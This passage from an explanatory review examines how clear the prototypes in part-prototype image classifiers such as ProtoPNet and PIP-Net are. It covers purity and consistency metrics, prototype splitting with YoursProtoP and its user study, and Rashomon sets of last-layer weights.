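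How a model is trained seems to matter more than how many prototypes it has. ProtoPNet, with ten prototypes per species and ResNet-34 as the underlying network, had a consistency of 15.1%. Huang and colleagues raised this to 70.6% with the same number of prototypes. Among other changes, they made the network's later layers preserve more accurately where things are in the photograph, and they stopped prototypes from affecting the scores of other species.

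### What these measures miss

Purity and consistency rank ProtoPNet and ProtoPool in opposite orders, so at least one of these measures is a poor guide to how mixed a prototype is. Purity is calculated from only the strongest matches. If a prototype responded to every sun with an activation of 6.0 and to every dog with 5.8, its ten strongest matches would all be suns, and it would have the maximum purity of 1 despite being mixed. Consistency includes weaker matches too, but only within one species. A prototype that responded to the crest of every cardinal would count as consistent even if it also responded to the wing of another species.

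One remedy is to check every patch that clearly activates the prototype. *PIP Net* did this for its ImageNet model, counting every patch with an activation above 0.5. Purity was still 92%, which is stronger evidence of clear prototypes than the result from the ten best patches on CUB.

Low purity scores can also be misleading. Some of PIP-Net's prototypes respond to anything bright blue, or to human skin or tree leaves. A person would understand these at once, but their purity is low because they don't belong to a single body part. A low score can also mean the box is in the wrong place. Scores improved when positions were tracked better, which suggests that misplaced boxes were part of ProtoPNet's problem.

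### Measurements at different sizes

A proper test of the argument would train the same model with different numbers of prototypes and measure how clear the prototypes are each time. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) made the closest available comparison in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. They trained six kinds of prototype network on CUB with three and with five prototypes per species, using each of three underlying networks.

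They measured consistency as Huang and colleagues did and added a distinctiveness score. The distinctiveness score is 100% when the regions marked by a species' prototypes do not overlap, and close to 0% when the prototypes all mark the same place. The table gives averages over the three underlying networks.

| Model | Consistency, 3 per species | Consistency, 5 per species | Distinctiveness, 3 per species | Distinctiveness, 5 per species |
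|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.9% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 4.1% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| ProtoPool | 24.0% | 26.3% | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| TesNet | 43.3% | 59.2% | 42.6% | 81.7% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 50.3% | 57.8% | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 56.1% | 59.9% | 90.4% | 95.6% |

Consistency was higher with five prototypes in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and the average gain over all 18 was 5 percentage points. This agrees with the claim that fewer prototypes are less clear. But TesNet accounts for about half of the total gain, and the results have no margins of error, so a few unusual training runs could have produced much of the gain.

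The distinctiveness scores fit the argument less well. The prototypes overlapped more with three per species than with five in 17 of the 18 comparisons, whereas each would be expected to mark a different part if three were too few. ProtoPNet's three prototypes marked almost the same place, so they repeated one part of the bird and left most of it unrepresented.

Even with three prototypes per species, these networks have up to 600, more than the 495 in the purest PIP-Net. The comparison leaves out the sizes where a shortage is most likely, such as one prototype per species or a pool of 50. Nobody seems to have measured purity or consistency in one model across that whole range, so the central claim that reducing the number of prototypes makes them mixed is still largely untested for birds.

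### Splitting a mixed prototype

One solution to a mixed prototype is to replace it with two. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, introduce YoursProtoP, which does this on a trained PIP-Net. They call a prototype inconsistent if its best-matching patches contain at least two separate groups that show different things, with at least two patches in each group.

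To find such prototypes without looking at hundreds of them, the method compares the vectors of each prototype's best patches and links those that are similar. It then searches for groups in which every patch has a link to every other. A prototype with two such groups is a candidate, and those with the least similar groups come first. The method splits each one as follows:

1. Copy the prototype, along with its weights in the last layer.
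2. Sort the patches into concept A, concept B and a reference set of patches that belong to other prototypes. Either a person or the software can choose A and B.
3. Train the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
4. Reset the weights of the two prototypes in the last layer and train them for one pass through the data.

PIP-Net makes the third step easier because the shares of all prototypes at a patch add up to 1. If the original prototype had a share of 0.9 at a bird's head, it and its copy would each have about 0.47 just after copying. Training then raises one share, which lowers the other. For patches in the reference set, training penalises both prototypes until their shares fall below about 0.1.

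Michalski and colleagues automatically split the ten most inconsistent prototypes of a PIP-Net trained on CUB. The purity of these prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. One prototype had responded to both heads and wings, and splitting it gave one prototype for each.

Their results table compares the 0.90 with the average purity of whole models such as ProtoPNet. The comparison is not like-for-like because the 0.90 covers only the prototypes that the method split. *PIP Net* reports an average of 0.92 for all the prototypes of the same design.

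On the computer-generated FunnyBirds dataset, accuracy did fall as the number of splits increased. The first few splits brought the largest gains in clarity, so it would make sense to split only the worst prototypes.

### What people judged in the YoursProtoP study

A study of the method had 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. Each participant saw the ten prototypes the software had ranked as most inconsistent. For each one, they decided whether its patches fell into at least two distinct groups and, if so, labelled each patch A, B or something else. The method then split the prototype by these labels, and the participant judged whether each new prototype was more consistent than the original.

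| | CUB | Stanford Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| New prototypes judged more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Agreement between participants on labels | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Agreement between participants and software | 92% | 78% | 54% |
| Average time | 6 min 9 s | 9 min 45 s | 7 min 58 s |

People judged more than nine in ten of the bird prototypes to be inconsistent, although prototypes chosen in the same way had an average purity of 0.84. Purity evidently misses much of what people notice. One likely reason is that it ignores colour, so a red throat and a white throat count as the same part.

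These percentages do not measure how common mixed prototypes are in PIP-Net, because participants saw only the ten worst. The question also made it easy to report a mixed prototype, since almost any ten patches can be split into two groups by someone looking for a difference, and the study had no ordinary prototypes for comparison. For the final judgement, each participant compared the original with a version based on their own labels, which probably made them more favourable to that version.

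Michalski and colleagues suggest that agreement on pets may have been low because those prototypes contained more than two concepts, and they propose splitting such prototypes in several rounds. But agreement could also have been low because people divide up a cat's face in different ways, in which case no single set of prototypes would seem clear to everyone.

Each split adds one prototype, so ten splits would enlarge a PIP-Net from 495 prototypes to 505. That small increase is worthwhile if the new prototypes are clearer. Checking the whole model would take much longer, about five hours for one person at the pace of the bird study, though perhaps less if most prototypes needed no splitting.

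The study measured whether the patches looked more alike, not whether people understood the model's decisions better. In the sun-and-dog example, a test of understanding could ask people whether the children would be happy in a scene with a dog but no sun. Someone who saw only a sun patch for the mixed prototype would probably say no, and someone who saw both prototypes after the split would say yes.

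### Whether a small set is unique

Even if every prototype means one thing, a different set of prototypes or different weights might have worked just as well. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* shows why a model's reliance on a wing and a beak doesn't mean that these are the parts that identify the species. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a certain kind whose training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is below a chosen limit.

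Finding every such prototype network is impossible in practice, so the method keeps the underlying network and the prototypes fixed and varies only the weights in the last layer. It also allows each prototype to count only towards its own class. If w* is the best list of weights, the loss for any other list w is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is a table of numbers that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The acceptable weights then form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around w*. Along its longest directions, the weights can change a great deal while the loss hardly changes.

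When two prototypes are near duplicates, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the model's predictions. Suppose two wing prototypes of one species are always about equally active, and have activations of 4.0 and 3.9 on one photograph. With weights of 1 and 1, they add 7.9 points to the species' score. With weights of 2 and 0, they add 8.0, and with 0 and 2, they add 7.8. The first explanation would show both prototypes, but the other two would show only one each.

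The method tests whether a prototype is essential by searching for acceptable weights in which that prototype's weight is zero. The researchers removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one after another, from networks trained on birds, cars and dogs. The method preserved accuracy on the test photographs with all six underlying networks. Accuracy also held when they deleted the prototypes and recalculated the other weights, but not when they set the prototypes' weights to zero without adjusting the rest.

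In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. The new explanation would be as true of the new model as the old explanation was of the original. But neither weight measures how important a part is for recognising the bird, because the other model does equally well using a different part.

The Rashomon set in these experiments covers only part of the possible variation, since the prototypes never change. Retraining the whole network might produce quite different ones. However, *Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025) trained prototypes on pulse and movement data from wearable sensors with ten random starting points and found nearly identical arrangements each time. But it compared the arrangements by looking at scatter plots, and it learned the prototypes without class labels.

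The experiments did not start from deliberately small models, and such models may allow fewer alternative sets of prototypes. If a network for the clip-art scenes has one prototype for suns and one for dogs, neither can be removed without losing accuracy. If it has ten of each, all but one of each could be removed, and the choice of which to keep would be arbitrary.
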